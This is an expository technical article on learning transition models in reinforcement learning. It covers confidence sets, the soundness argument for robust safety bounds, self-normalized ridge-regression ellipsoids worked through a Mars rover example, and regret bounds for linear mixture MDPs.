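# Linear, Low-Rank and Kernel Transition Models and the Confidence Sets Learned for Them

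## Transition models, confidence sets and the cost of counting states

A transition model describes how a system moves from one state to the next when something acts on it. Engineers, statisticians and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn to act from experience) use such models to predict what a robot or a power grid will do under a given way of controlling it. They usually do not know the transition probabilities in advance and have to estimate them from records of the system's behaviour. If they estimate the probabilities separately for each state, the amount of data they need grows with the number of states, which is enormous for most systems of practical interest. Linear, low-rank and kernel transition models are meant to avoid this by assuming that transitions depend on the state only through a limited number of features, so that the data requirement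 grows with the number of features instead.

Finite data never identify a single model, so a careful learner keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data. The question for safety is whether a property that holds for every model in the set also holds for the real system.

### Policies, values and the probability of staying safe

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel P, the rule that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ from a state s and an action a. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. In the episodic version, which Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision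 Making*, use, each run of the system lasts a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average:

V_P(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H].

The subscript is there because the same policy earns different amounts under different kernels.

The probability of staying safe is also a value. Suppose some states are marked unsafe, and the model is altered so that the system never leaves an unsafe state once it enters one, which does not change the probability of getting there. If the only reward is 1 for being in a safe state at the last step, the total reward is 1 on every run that avoided the unsafe states and 0 on every other run, so its average is the probability of staying safe for H steps. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), a work on verifying systems by sampling them, uses no horizon and defines the value of a state as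 the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a target set. If the target is the set of unsafe states, this is the failure probability of the worst policy, and subtracting it from 1 gives a lower bound on the safety probability of every policy.

### How far apart two kernels are

Comparing an estimated kernel with the true one requires a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is total variation distance, which *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019) defines as

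TV(p, q) = sup over events A of {p(A) − q(A)},

the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. With finitely many outcomes it equals half the L1 distance, the sum of |p(s′) − q(s′)| over all s′. Suppose a model predicts that a rover reaches its next waypoint with probability 0.90, stays put with 0.08 and falls into a crater with 0.02, while the true probabilities are 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07. The L1 distance is 0.10 and the total variation distance is 0.05. The event that attains it is the fall into the crater.

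Errors of this size add up over a run. Foster and Rakhlin prove a version of the simulation lemma, which applies to two MDPs with the same starting distribution and rewards, and total reward between 0 and 1. A policy's values in the two MDPs differ by at most the sum, over the H steps, of the expected total variation distance between the kernels at the state-action pairs the policy visits. If the kernels are within ε of each other everywhere, the values are within Hε. At ε = 0.05 and twenty steps the bound is 1, the largest difference possible. The lemma is not very loose here. If the model gives no chance of failure and the true chance is 5% at every step, the model predicts certain safety over twenty steps, but the true probability is 0.95²⁰, about 0.36.

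### The soundness argument

A confidence set 𝒞 is a set of models, computed from data, that contains the true kernel P* with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability refers to the data. P* is fixed, and a learner who repeated the whole exercise many times would end up with a set that misses P* in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Given such a set, a safety guarantee takes two lines:

1. If P* is in 𝒞, then min over P in 𝒞 of V_P(π) ≤ V_P*(π), because P* is one of the kernels over which the minimum runs.
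2. P* is in 𝒞 with probability at least 1 − δ, so the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The left-hand side is the robust value of π, its worst value over the set. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) proves a theorem of this form for its learned sets.

Line 1 holds for all policies at once whenever P* is in 𝒞, so a designer can look at the data, search for the policy with the best robust value and certify it with no further loss of confidence. The argument also holds if a larger set replaces 𝒞. Schnitzer and colleagues use larger sets that are easier to handle, because finding the exact minimum can be NP-hard when the same unknown quantity affects many states. The argument is valid for a confidence set of any size, even the set of all kernels, which has δ = 0. But the worst probability of staying safe over that set is typically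 zero, so the difficulty is finding a small set that still contains P*.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with proofs of safety relative to a world model with quantified errors. A confidence set is one way to quantify those errors, and the two lines above would extend such a proof from the model to the world.

Showing that P* lies in 𝒞 requires a statistical inequality and realizability, the assumption that the true system belongs exactly to the class of models under consideration. Realizability is a weak assumption when the class contains every possible kernel on a finite list of states, since it requires only that the list be complete and that the next state not depend on anything outside it. For any narrower class, it is a substantial assumption.

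### What counting costs

The direct way to learn a kernel is to count how often each next state followed a given state-action pair and divide by the number of visits to that pair. One of two common ways to put a confidence set around these frequencies is to give each transition probability its own interval and split δ among them. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate this with a die. If a given face never comes up in five throws, its interval at δ = 0.1 still runs from 0 to 0.55.

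The other takes all distributions within some L1 distance of the observed frequencies. The radius comes from an inequality of Weissman and colleagues, which *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) applies to transition estimates. A simple counting argument recovers it. An L1 error of at least ε means that the estimate is wrong by at least ε/2 on some event, that is, on some subset of the S possible next states. There are 2^S subsets, and two of them (the empty set and the full set) can never be wrong. For any one of the others, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of overestimating its probability by ε/2 after n samples at exp(−nε²/2). Adding up the chances gives

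Pr(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nε²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε yields a radius of about

√(2(S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The required number of samples grows linearly with the number of states S but only logarithmically with 1/δ. With S = 10⁶, which is fewer states than twenty on/off variables can produce, a radius of 0.1 requires n ≈ 2 × 693,000 / 0.01, or about 1.4 × 10⁸ samples of one state-action pair. Tightening δ from 0.05 to one in a billion changes this by less than one part in ten thousand. With ten actions there are 10⁷ pairs, and the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ samples. This radius corresponds to a total variation error of 0.05 per step, which is useless at twenty steps by the simulation lemma, as shown earlier. A pair that never appears in the data has no estimate, so Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted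 Human Feedback*, give it a radius of 2, the largest possible L1 distance.

The inequality is tight, at least in its dependence on S. For a distribution over K outcomes, *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives (K + ln(1/δ))/n as the best achievable rate for squared total variation error, in the worst case and up to constants. The radius above corresponds to a squared total variation error of about 0.35 S/n. If a procedure reliably produced much smaller confidence sets, any point in such a set would be a more accurate estimate than this rate allows.

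There are two partial solutions. Often each action can lead to only a few next states, and the designer knows which. With ten possible successors, and δ = 0.05 shared among all 10⁷ pairs, the same formula gives about 5,200 samples per pair. That is far fewer, but the learner still has to visit every pair, so the total is about 5 × 10¹⁰. According to Meggendorfer and colleagues, methods that estimate every transition in this way often solve models with tens of thousands of transitions, and their refinements reduce the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

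The second way to avoid the dependence on S is to estimate less than the whole kernel. Estimating the probability that the next state falls in one fixed set, to within 0.05 and at δ = 0.05, takes about 740 samples however many states there are. Foster and Rakhlin's analysis of a tabular learning algorithm shows a similar difference. The error in averaging one fixed function of the next state shrinks like √(log(·)/n), with S only inside the logarithm, while the error that holds for all functions at once is larger by a factor of √S. An algorithm that only has to find a good policy can exploit this difference, but checking arbitrary safety properties against the learned set requires estimating much more of the kernel, which takes a factor of S more samples.

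### What a feature map offers instead

Counting estimates the transition probabilities of each state-action pair only from visits to that pair. A feature map φ turns each pair (s, a) into a vector of d numbers, and the model assumes that the transition probabilities depend on the pair only through that vector, usually linearly. An observation of one pair then helps estimate the transitions of every pair whose features overlap with its own.

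In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller on Earth communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a message gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where v₁ and v₂ are known coefficients for that position and θ₁ and θ₂ are the reliabilities of the channels. Only θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown, however many positions there are. Suppose data from places that rely on a single channel put θ₁ between 0.90 and 0.94 and θ₂ between 0.70 and 0.76. At a position with v = (0.5, 0.5), the probability must then lie between 0.80 and 0.85, even if the rover has never been there. Estimating the probability from counts at that position alone would leave the interval from 0 to 1. In general, the set of plausible parameters is smaller than a box of separate intervals, and for linear regression it is an ellipsoid.

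A small class of models is not enough by itself to make learning efficient. Foster and Rakhlin present a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which the true MDP is one of only S candidates, with two actions. In ordinary statistical learning, picking from S candidates takes a number of samples that grows like ln S, which is about 14 for a million candidates. In this MDP class, every algorithm has an expected regret (its total shortfall against the best policy over T episodes) of order √(min{S, 2^H} · T) or worse. Once the horizon H exceeds about twenty steps, a learner facing a million states therefore needs on the order of a million episodes before its average shortfall becomes small. Assuming that the best achievable future reward is linear in d known features is not enough either, since the worst-case regret is still exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller. This is why the main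 model families put the structure into the transitions themselves.

| Family | Known | Unknown | What plays the role of dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture model: P(s′ \| s, a) = Σᵢ θᵢ Pᵢ(s′ \| s, a) | The d base kernels Pᵢ | The weights θ | d, the number of base kernels |
| Linear MDP: P(s′ \| s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) | The feature map φ | The d measures μ | d, the length of φ |
| Low-rank MDP: same formula | The rank d, and a class of candidate feature maps | Both φ and μ | d, together with the size of the candidate class |
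| Kernel model: s′ = f(s, a) + noise | A similarity function between state-action pairs, and a bound on the complexity of f | The function f | The information gain γ, which measures how much n observations can reveal about f |
| Linear dynamical system: s′ = As + Ba + noise | The linear form and the type of noise | The matrices A and B | The number of state variables plus the number of control inputs |

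In the table, the "kernel" of a kernel model is the similarity function, which is unrelated to the transition kernel P. The meaning of "low-rank MDP" varies between authors. Foster and Rakhlin use it for the case where φ is known, which the table lists as the linear MDP.

Foster and Rakhlin point out that the tabular case is itself a linear MDP. If each state-action pair has its own coordinate, so that d is the number of pairs, every transition kernel on those states fits the formula. The model then places no restriction on the kernel, but it also gives no reduction in dimension. Any smaller d excludes some kernels. If P* is one of them, the premise of line 1 of the soundness argument fails, but the worst-case calculation still returns a number that looks just as trustworthy.

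## Confidence ellipsoids for linear regression

Every transmission in the Mars rover example is a noisy observation of the success probability v·θ, so estimating the two channel reliabilities in θ is a linear regression problem. Learning in linear mixture models, linear MDPs and linear dynamical systems also reduces to linear regression. A safety argument requires a confidence set for θ that is valid whatever rule the rover used to decide where to transmit. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives the standard construction, with a proof short enough to include in full.

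### The estimate and its two errors

The data are feature vectors φ₁, …, φₙ of length d and outcomes yᵢ = φᵢ·θ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is noise. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number c

E[exp(cηᵢ) | everything up to and including φᵢ] ≤ exp(c²R²/2).

Under this condition, the noise has mean zero given the past, and large values are about as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Any zero-mean noise that stays within an interval of length 2R satisfies it. A transmission either succeeds (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), so the noise y − v·θ lies in an interval of length 1 and the condition holds with R = ½.

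Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², where λ > 0 and ‖θ‖ is the ordinary length of the vector. The solution is

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

Λ is the Gram matrix. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀΛu equals λ plus the sum of the squared components of the data along u, so it is large in directions that the data have explored. Substituting the formula for yᵢ gives

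θ̂ − θ = Λ⁻¹Z − λΛ⁻¹θ, with Z = Σ φᵢηᵢ.

The first term is accumulated noise. The second is the pull towards zero that the penalty introduces. Write ‖x‖_Λ for √(xᵀΛx), a length that gives more weight to the well-explored directions. In this length the triangle inequality yields

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Λ ≤ ‖Z‖_Λ⁻¹ + λ‖θ‖_Λ⁻¹.

Every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so the last term is at most √λ·‖θ‖. The remaining term is ‖Z‖_Λ⁻¹, which statisticians call self-normalised because Λ, which sets the scale, comes from the same data as the sum Z.

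### Bounding the noise at every sample size

Fix a vector u and consider

Mₙ(u) = exp(u·Zₙ/R − ½ Σ (u·φᵢ)²).

The n-th observation multiplies this by exp((u·φₙ)ηₙ/R − ½(u·φₙ)²). By the sub-Gaussian condition with c = u·φₙ/R, the expected value of that factor, given the past, is at most 1. So Mₙ(u) is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value is never above its current value. Since it starts at 1, its expectation is always at most 1.

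If Z is large, Mₙ(u) is large for a u that points the right way. But the best u depends on the noise, and the argument so far holds only for a u chosen in advance. The method of mixtures, which goes back to Robbins and Siegmund (1970), solves this by averaging Mₙ(u) over all u at once. Take the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I/λ. The average is again a supermartingale that starts at 1, and the integral has a closed form. The weights contribute a factor exp(−½λ‖u‖²), which combines with the sum in Mₙ(u) to give exp(u·Zₙ/R − ½uᵀΛₙu). Completing the square then gives

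M̄ₙ = λ^{d/2} · det(Λₙ)^{−½} · exp(‖Zₙ‖²_Λ⁻¹ / (2R²)).

The ridge penalty and the mixing weights use the same λ, which is why the ridge Gram matrix appears here.

A gambler who starts with one dollar in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding twenty. In general, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 1/δ at some time with probability at most δ. This is Ville's inequality. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove the case they need by stopping the process at the first sample size at which the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, M̄ₙ stays below 1/δ for all n, and solving for Zₙ gives

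‖Zₙ‖_Λ⁻¹ ≤ R √(2 ln(det(Λₙ)^½ / (λ^{d/2} δ))) for all n at once.

Adding the penalty term gives the confidence ellipsoid: with probability at least 1 − δ, ‖θ̂ − θ‖_Λ ≤ β at every sample size, where

β = R √(2 ln(det(Λ)^½ / (λ^{d/2} δ))) + √λ·‖θ‖.

(Some displayed formulas in the 2011 paper print the determinant of λI with exponent +½. The derivation gives −½, as here.) Since ‖θ‖ is unknown, the designer has to substitute an upper bound on it. The ellipsoid has its centre at θ̂ and is longest in the directions with the least data. At a new feature vector φ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into an interval around φ·θ̂ with half-width

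β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

All these intervals come from one ellipsoid, so they hold together for every φ, with no further division of δ.

### Why the data may be adaptive

The supermartingale step restricts how the data arose only by requiring that each φᵢ be settled before the noise ηᵢ occurs. The rover may therefore use all earlier results to choose its next position. Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, point out that even an adversary may choose φᵢ if it has seen only the earlier rounds.

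The classical ellipsoid from textbook regression does not have this property. It is exact for fixed feature vectors and independent normal noise, but *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) explains that it is no longer valid once the feature vectors depend on the data. Suppose a tester transmits once on a channel whose reliability is 0.5. If the message fails, she gives up on the channel, and if it succeeds, she sends many more. Half the time the observed success rate is 0, and otherwise it is close to 0.5, so it averages about 0.25. Learning algorithms similarly abandon options that looked bad early on. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list several earlier papers whose proofs went wrong because they overlooked this dependence.

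The data must still meet two conditions. First, whether an observation is recorded must not depend on its outcome. If the rover's log omits failed transmissions, the estimated reliability will be close to 1 whatever the true reliability is. Second, the average of y given φ must equal φ·θ, since otherwise the "noise" contains a systematic error that does not average out.

### How the radius grows

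The determinant of Λ is the product of its d eigenvalues. If no feature vector is longer than L, the eigenvalues add up to at most dλ + nL², and for a given sum the product is largest when they are all equal. Hence

ln det(Λₙ) ≤ d ln(λ + nL²/d),

and the noise part of β is at most R√(d ln(1 + nL²/(dλ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)). The number of states does not appear. If the data are spread evenly over the feature directions, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is at most about √(d/n), so the half-width is of order d√(ln n / n). The sample size needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly as d², up to logarithms.

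Each new observation also multiplies the determinant by 1 + φₙᵀΛₙ₋₁⁻¹φₙ, so it takes little computation to update. The logarithm of the determinant is a running total of how unfamiliar each feature vector was when it arrived. (Half of this total, suitably scaled, is the information gain that replaces d in kernel models.) Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues deduce that the sum of the squared widths φₙᵀΛₙ₋₁⁻¹φₙ, each capped at 1, is at most 2 ln(det(Λₙ)/λᵈ). For d = 2, λ = 1, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a thousand observations, this bound is at most about 24.9. So at most 99 of the thousand observations can have a width above 0.5, however the feature vectors were chosen. The bound grows with d, so a learner can keep encountering unfamiliar feature vectors only if d is large.

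### The rover's numbers

Suppose the rover makes 500 transmissions at positions with v = (1, 0) and 500 at positions with v = (0, 1), and the designer sets λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then Λ is 501 times the identity matrix. Both reliabilities lie between 0 and 1, so ‖θ‖ is at most √2, and

β = ½√(2 ln(501/0.05)) + √2 ≈ 2.15 + 1.41 = 3.56.

At a new position with v = (0.7, 0.3), √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v) = √(0.58/501) ≈ 0.034, and the half-width is about 0.12. If the two channels succeeded in 92% and 73% of the trials, the model predicts a success probability of about 0.86, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.98.

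For a plan this simple, Hoeffding's inequality gives narrower intervals. Applied to each channel with failure probability δ/2, it yields a half-width of 0.066 per channel, and therefore the same half-width at (0.7, 0.3). If the designer had chosen that one position before seeing any data, a half-width of 0.046 would be enough.

Much of the gap comes from one loose bound in the proof. The penalty term is λ‖θ‖_Λ⁻¹, which here is at most √2/√501 ≈ 0.06, but the formula for β replaces it with √λ·‖θ‖ = 1.41, the value it would have with no data. An intermediate line in the proof by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues keeps the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, and using that line gives a radius of 2.21 and a half-width of 0.075. The formula for β is still the usual choice because it also holds when some direction has no data.

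The ellipsoid is still wider than Hoeffding's interval, but it holds at every sample size simultaneously, without an upper limit. Hoeffding's interval is valid for 500 trials per channel, fixed in advance, and one look at the result. If controllers recompute it after every transmission, then by the law of the iterated logarithm it will exclude the true reliability at some point with probability 1. Controllers who stop testing as soon as the interval clears the required reliability would approve links that just miss the requirement far more often than δ suggests. One repair is to split δ over every possible number of trials up to a thousand on each channel, which widens the interval at 500 trials to 0.106. The ellipsoid can also be computed from transmissions at a thousand different positions that each use both channels. The two Hoeffding intervals cannot, because the rover has no separate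 count for either channel.

The radius also grows slowly. After a million trials per channel, its noise part has grown from 2.15 to 2.90, while √(vᵀΛ⁻¹v) has shrunk by a factor of about 45.

The shape of the ellipsoid matters more than its radius. If the rover sends all 1,000 messages at v = (1, 0), the determinant is smaller and β falls to 3.21. But the half-width at (0.7, 0.3) is now 0.97, too wide to be informative about a probability, because the rover has never tried the second channel.

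Constants also matter when the output has to be a usable safety bound. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues quote an earlier radius from Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), which has an extra logarithmic factor and a much larger constant than theirs. For the rover, this earlier radius is about 86, so the interval at (0.7, 0.3) would contain every number between 0 and 1.

### Whether the price is necessary

With fixed feature vectors and normal noise, the classical radius is R times the square root of a chi-squared quantile with d degrees of freedom. It grows like √d and does not depend on n. For the rover it would be 1.22, against 2.15 for the noise part of β. Part of this difference is unavoidable if the data may be adaptive. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) cites Lattimore's (2023) result that the continuous-time counterpart of the self-normalised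 bound cannot be improved for general adaptive data. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on the width of any interval for a single linear combination of the parameters, if the interval must stay valid under adaptive collection. The difference is largest for a single coordinate of θ. When the feature vectors are fixed, the appropriately scaled error of its least-squares estimate does not depend on d. According to *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023), no estimator has this property when the collection rule is arbitrary.

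These worst-case results leave some room for improvement. In *Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Linear Bandits Using Tail Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2023) let the mixing distribution change as data arrive. They predict each outcome from the earlier ones, and good predictions make the confidence set smaller. They prove that their confidence bounds are tighter than the 2011 ones and confirm this in experiments.

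A smaller radius than the theory prescribes can still work for maximising reward. LinUCB always takes the action with the highest upper confidence limit. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that its average regret, meaning its average shortfall against the best action, goes to zero for any fixed positive radius, provided that the set of actions has a smoothly curved boundary, as a ball does. In their experiments on the unit ball, total regret still grew at the predicted √T rate when the ellipsoids excluded the true parameter in most rounds. On a two-dimensional polygon, which has corners and flat sides, too small a radius leads with constant probability to regret that grows linearly. Because a learner that performs well may have confidence sets that usually exclude the true parameter, and the soundness argument fails for such sets, a designer who tunes the radius until the system earns good rewards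 gets no safety guarantee from them.

### Weaker assumptions in recent work

The 2011 radius is still in routine use. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it with λ = 1 to historical logs and adds a separate allowance in case the logs come from a different environment. But since about 2024, several groups have weakened the assumptions behind the 2011 radius.

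The most relevant change for safety is replacing R² with the variance of the noise. For outcomes that are 0 or 1, R = ½ is the standard deviation of a fair coin, but dangerous failures are usually rare. If a link fails 1% of the time, the standard deviation is only about 0.1. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (Ziemann, 2024) proves a bound that uses the variance. The mixing step is difficult because an exponential inequality based on the variance holds only for u in a bounded region, whereas normal weights spread over the whole space. Ziemann instead uses weights that are uniform on an ellipsoid, and the determinant term becomes the logarithm of a ratio of volumes. For the 1% link, the noise part of the radius would fall to roughly a fifth. But the bound requires bounded noise and features, and enough data for the estimate to be fairly accurate already. It also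 uses the largest variance over all observations, so a single test position where the link works half the time raises the standard deviation in the bound to ½.

*Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales* (2026) addresses that last weakness by weighting each observation by its own variance. It applies, for example, to the logistic model, in which an outcome is 1 with probability m, an S-shaped function of φ·θ, and has variance m(1 − m). The rover's link differs only in that m is linear in θ.

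Other methods estimate the variance from the data. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2026) gives a bound of this kind for bounded random vectors. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) gives a confidence set for regression, estimating the variance from the squared errors of forecasts made before each outcome. Poor forecasts make the set larger but not invalid. The set also needs no upper bound on ‖θ‖, because it is built from the sum of φᵢ(yᵢ − φᵢ·θ) for each candidate θ. At the true θ the terms have mean zero, so there is no penalty term to bound.

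Some systems have noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution, such as a vehicle on ground that occasionally gives way. Martinez-Taboada and colleagues cover noise that satisfies Bernstein's condition, which limits how fast the moments grow but allows some unbounded noise with heavier tails. They track the length of Λ^{−½}Z directly instead of mixing over directions. With this scaling, each observation adds a vector no longer than the size of its noise. Chugg and Ramdas's framework even covers noise that is symmetric around zero but has no finite mean, provided that the normalising matrix includes the observed squared noise.

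Many of these papers call their bounds dimension-free, which can mislead. Chugg and Ramdas use the term for a bound with no separate factor of d, and they note that d can still enter through the determinant. The 2011 bound is dimension-free in this sense, which helps when the data occupy only k of the d directions, since ln det Λ then grows like k ln n. An alternative by Whitehouse and colleagues depends on d times the logarithm of the ratio of the data matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and otherwise only on the iterated logarithm of the largest. It can be tighter when the data are balanced, as in the rover's plan, and looser when some directions have hardly any data.

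The regularisation λ has been harder to remove. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies the ratio with λ = 0. With a single feature, it proves a bound of order ln n with no assumptions on the size of the feature values. With two or more features, it proves that no non-trivial bound holds in general, even for feature vectors of length at most 1, because an adaptive rule can choose directions that make the unregularised ratio nearly as large as possible. The paper recovers a bound without λ or the determinant term when each feature vector is drawn with enough randomness that no small region of feature space is much more likely than under a fixed reference distribution. A rover that always drives to the position its algorithm ranks first does not meet this condition.

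## Linear mixture models and sets of transition models

The rover's ellipsoid bounds two channel reliabilities, whereas the soundness argument needs a set of transition kernels. The linear mixture model makes the step from one to the other immediate. Its kernel is

P_θ(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d P_d(s′ | s, a),

with known base kernels and unknown weights. A choice of θ fixes the probability of every transition, so a set of weight vectors is also a set of complete models of the system.

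Suppose an engineer has separate simulators of a vehicle on dry ground, wet ground and ice. A mixture with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) describes a vehicle that behaves like the dry simulator with probability 0.7 at every step, wherever it is. Mixtures of this kind can represent the case where one simulator is right and the engineer does not know which, but not a region that is icy in the north and dry in the south, because the weights cannot depend on the state.

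Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, give two further examples. The first is a queueing network with unknown arrival and service rates. Over a short time step, the chance that a queue grows or shrinks by one is nearly proportional to these rates, so the kernel is nearly linear in them. A single queue has two unknown rates, however long it can get. The second is Yang and Wang's model, P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀMψ(s′), with known feature vectors φ and ψ and an unknown matrix M. Each entry of M is the weight of one product φᵢ(s, a)ψⱼ(s′), so twenty features for the current state-action pair and thirty for the next state give d = 600.

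Such products need not be probability distributions, so Ayoub and colleagues let the base kernels be signed measures, which can assign negative values to events. The rover's model also needs signed measures. Its kernel P₀, in which every message fails, has a known weight of 1. Raising θ₁ moves probability from failure to success in proportion to v₁, so P₁ assigns +v₁ to success and −v₁ to failure. P₂ does the same with v₂.

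### From weights to kernels

If the base kernels are probability distributions, an error in the weights bounds the error in the kernel. The difference between P_θ and P_θ′ is Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)Pᵢ, and each Pᵢ has total mass 1, so at every state-action pair

TV(P_θ, P_θ′) ≤ ½ Σ|θᵢ − θ′ᵢ| ≤ ½√d · ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the true weights θ lie in an ellipsoid of radius β around θ̂, and m is the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix Λ, then ‖θ̂ − θ‖ is at most β/√m. The estimated kernel is then within ½β√(d/m) of the true one at every state-action pair, including those that never appear in the data.

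This bound is loose when two simulators are nearly identical. The data cannot separate their weights, so m stays small, even though the way weight is split between them hardly affects any prediction. A tighter bound comes from bounding the error in the probability of each event. For an event A, let p_A(s, a) be the vector of probabilities that the d base kernels give to A. The error in the probability of A is p_A·(θ̂ − θ), which is at most β√(p_AᵀΛ⁻¹p_A), and the total variation distance is the largest such error over all A. When two simulators are nearly identical, their entries in p_A are nearly equal, so errors in how weight is split between them almost cancel.

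A message in the rover example has only two outcomes, so the total variation error at a position equals the error in the success probability. With the balanced plan of 500 transmissions per channel, β = 3.56 and Λ = 501·I. If v₁ + v₂ is at most 1, the error is at most 3.56/√501 ≈ 0.16 at every position.

### Learning the weights from predicted values

The expected value of any function V of the next state is also linear in θ. Under P_θ it equals φ_V(s, a)·θ, where φ_V(s, a) is the vector of expected values of V under the base kernels. Once V is fixed, every observed V(s′) is a noisy linear measurement of θ, and the regression theory of the previous section applies. Value-targeted regression uses the learner's current estimate of future reward as V.

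The algorithm of Ayoub and colleagues, UCRL-VTR, repeats four steps in each episode:

1. Among the models in the current confidence set, find the one whose best policy would earn the most. Working backwards from the last step, compute that policy and its value functions V₁, …, V_H.
2. Follow the policy for H steps. After each transition, record V_{h+1}(s′), the predicted future reward from the state that actually came up.
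3. Fit θ̂ to all recorded values by least squares.
4. Keep every model whose predictions on the recorded data differ from those of θ̂ by at most a set total squared amount.

For linear mixtures, the set in step 4 is an ellipsoid with Gram matrix Σφ_Vφ_Vᵀ, plus λI if the fit has a ridge penalty. The planner computes its value functions before the episode begins, so each feature vector is fixed before its noise is drawn, as the ellipsoid requires. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, V(s′) lies between 0 and H. The noise then satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with R = H/2, and β grows like H√d.

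Step 1 is intractable for general model classes. In Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, the planner chooses θ separately at each state-action pair. This turns the maximisation into a formula for the best achievable future reward,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ_V(s, a)·θ̂ + β√(φ_VᵀΛ⁻¹φ_V), capped at H.

Choosing θ separately enlarges the set, so the guarantee still holds, and it avoids the hard problem of planning with one shared θ. A verifier would subtract the last term to get a lower bound on the value.

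For regret to be low, the learned model only needs to predict the planner's value functions accurately. Optimism makes the chosen model's predicted reward at least as high as the best achievable reward, so the regret in an episode is at most the predicted reward minus the policy's true expected reward. That difference is the sum, over the states visited, of the errors in predicting V_{h+1}(s′), the planner's value at the next state, plus random terms that average to zero.

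Each of these errors is at most 2β√(φ_VᵀΛ⁻¹φ_V). By the bound in the previous section, the sum of squared widths is at most of order d, up to logarithms. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that the widths over T = KH steps (K episodes) sum to at most about √(dT). Multiplying by β gives a regret of order dH√T. Ayoub and colleagues prove this bound in the form Õ(d√(H³K)), where the tilde hides logarithms. Their abstract gives Õ(d√(H³T)), which is larger by a factor of √H. Zhou and colleagues quote this larger rate for UCRL-VTR when the weights may differ between the H steps.

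Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. With d = 10 and H = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall drops to 1 (out of a maximum reward of 20) after d²H³ = 800,000 episodes. For a system with a million states, ten actions and no known structure, the worst-case lower bound that Ayoub and colleagues quote for counting-style problems implies about 4 × 10⁹ episodes for the same shortfall.

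### How good the regret bound is

Ayoub and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order H√(dK) on some linear mixture model, a factor of √(dH) below their upper bound. They left open which bound was loose. For weights that differ between steps, Zhou and colleagues closed the gap up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm whose regret is Õ(dH√T) and a lower bound of the same order.

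Their improvement comes from the noise being smaller than UCRL-VTR assumes. UCRL-VTR sets its radius as if V(s′) could be anywhere between 0 and H at every step. But the total reward of an episode also lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. By the law of total variance, this variance is the sum of the expected variances of the H steps, so the average variance per step is at most H/4. At H = 20, the typical standard deviation is at most about 2.2, whereas UCRL-VTR allows for 10.

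To use this, Zhou and colleagues estimate the variance of each value target and divide its squared error by the estimate, so that less noisy steps count for more. They also prove an inequality in which the radius grows like σ√d + R instead of R√d, where σ is the noise's standard deviation and R bounds its size.

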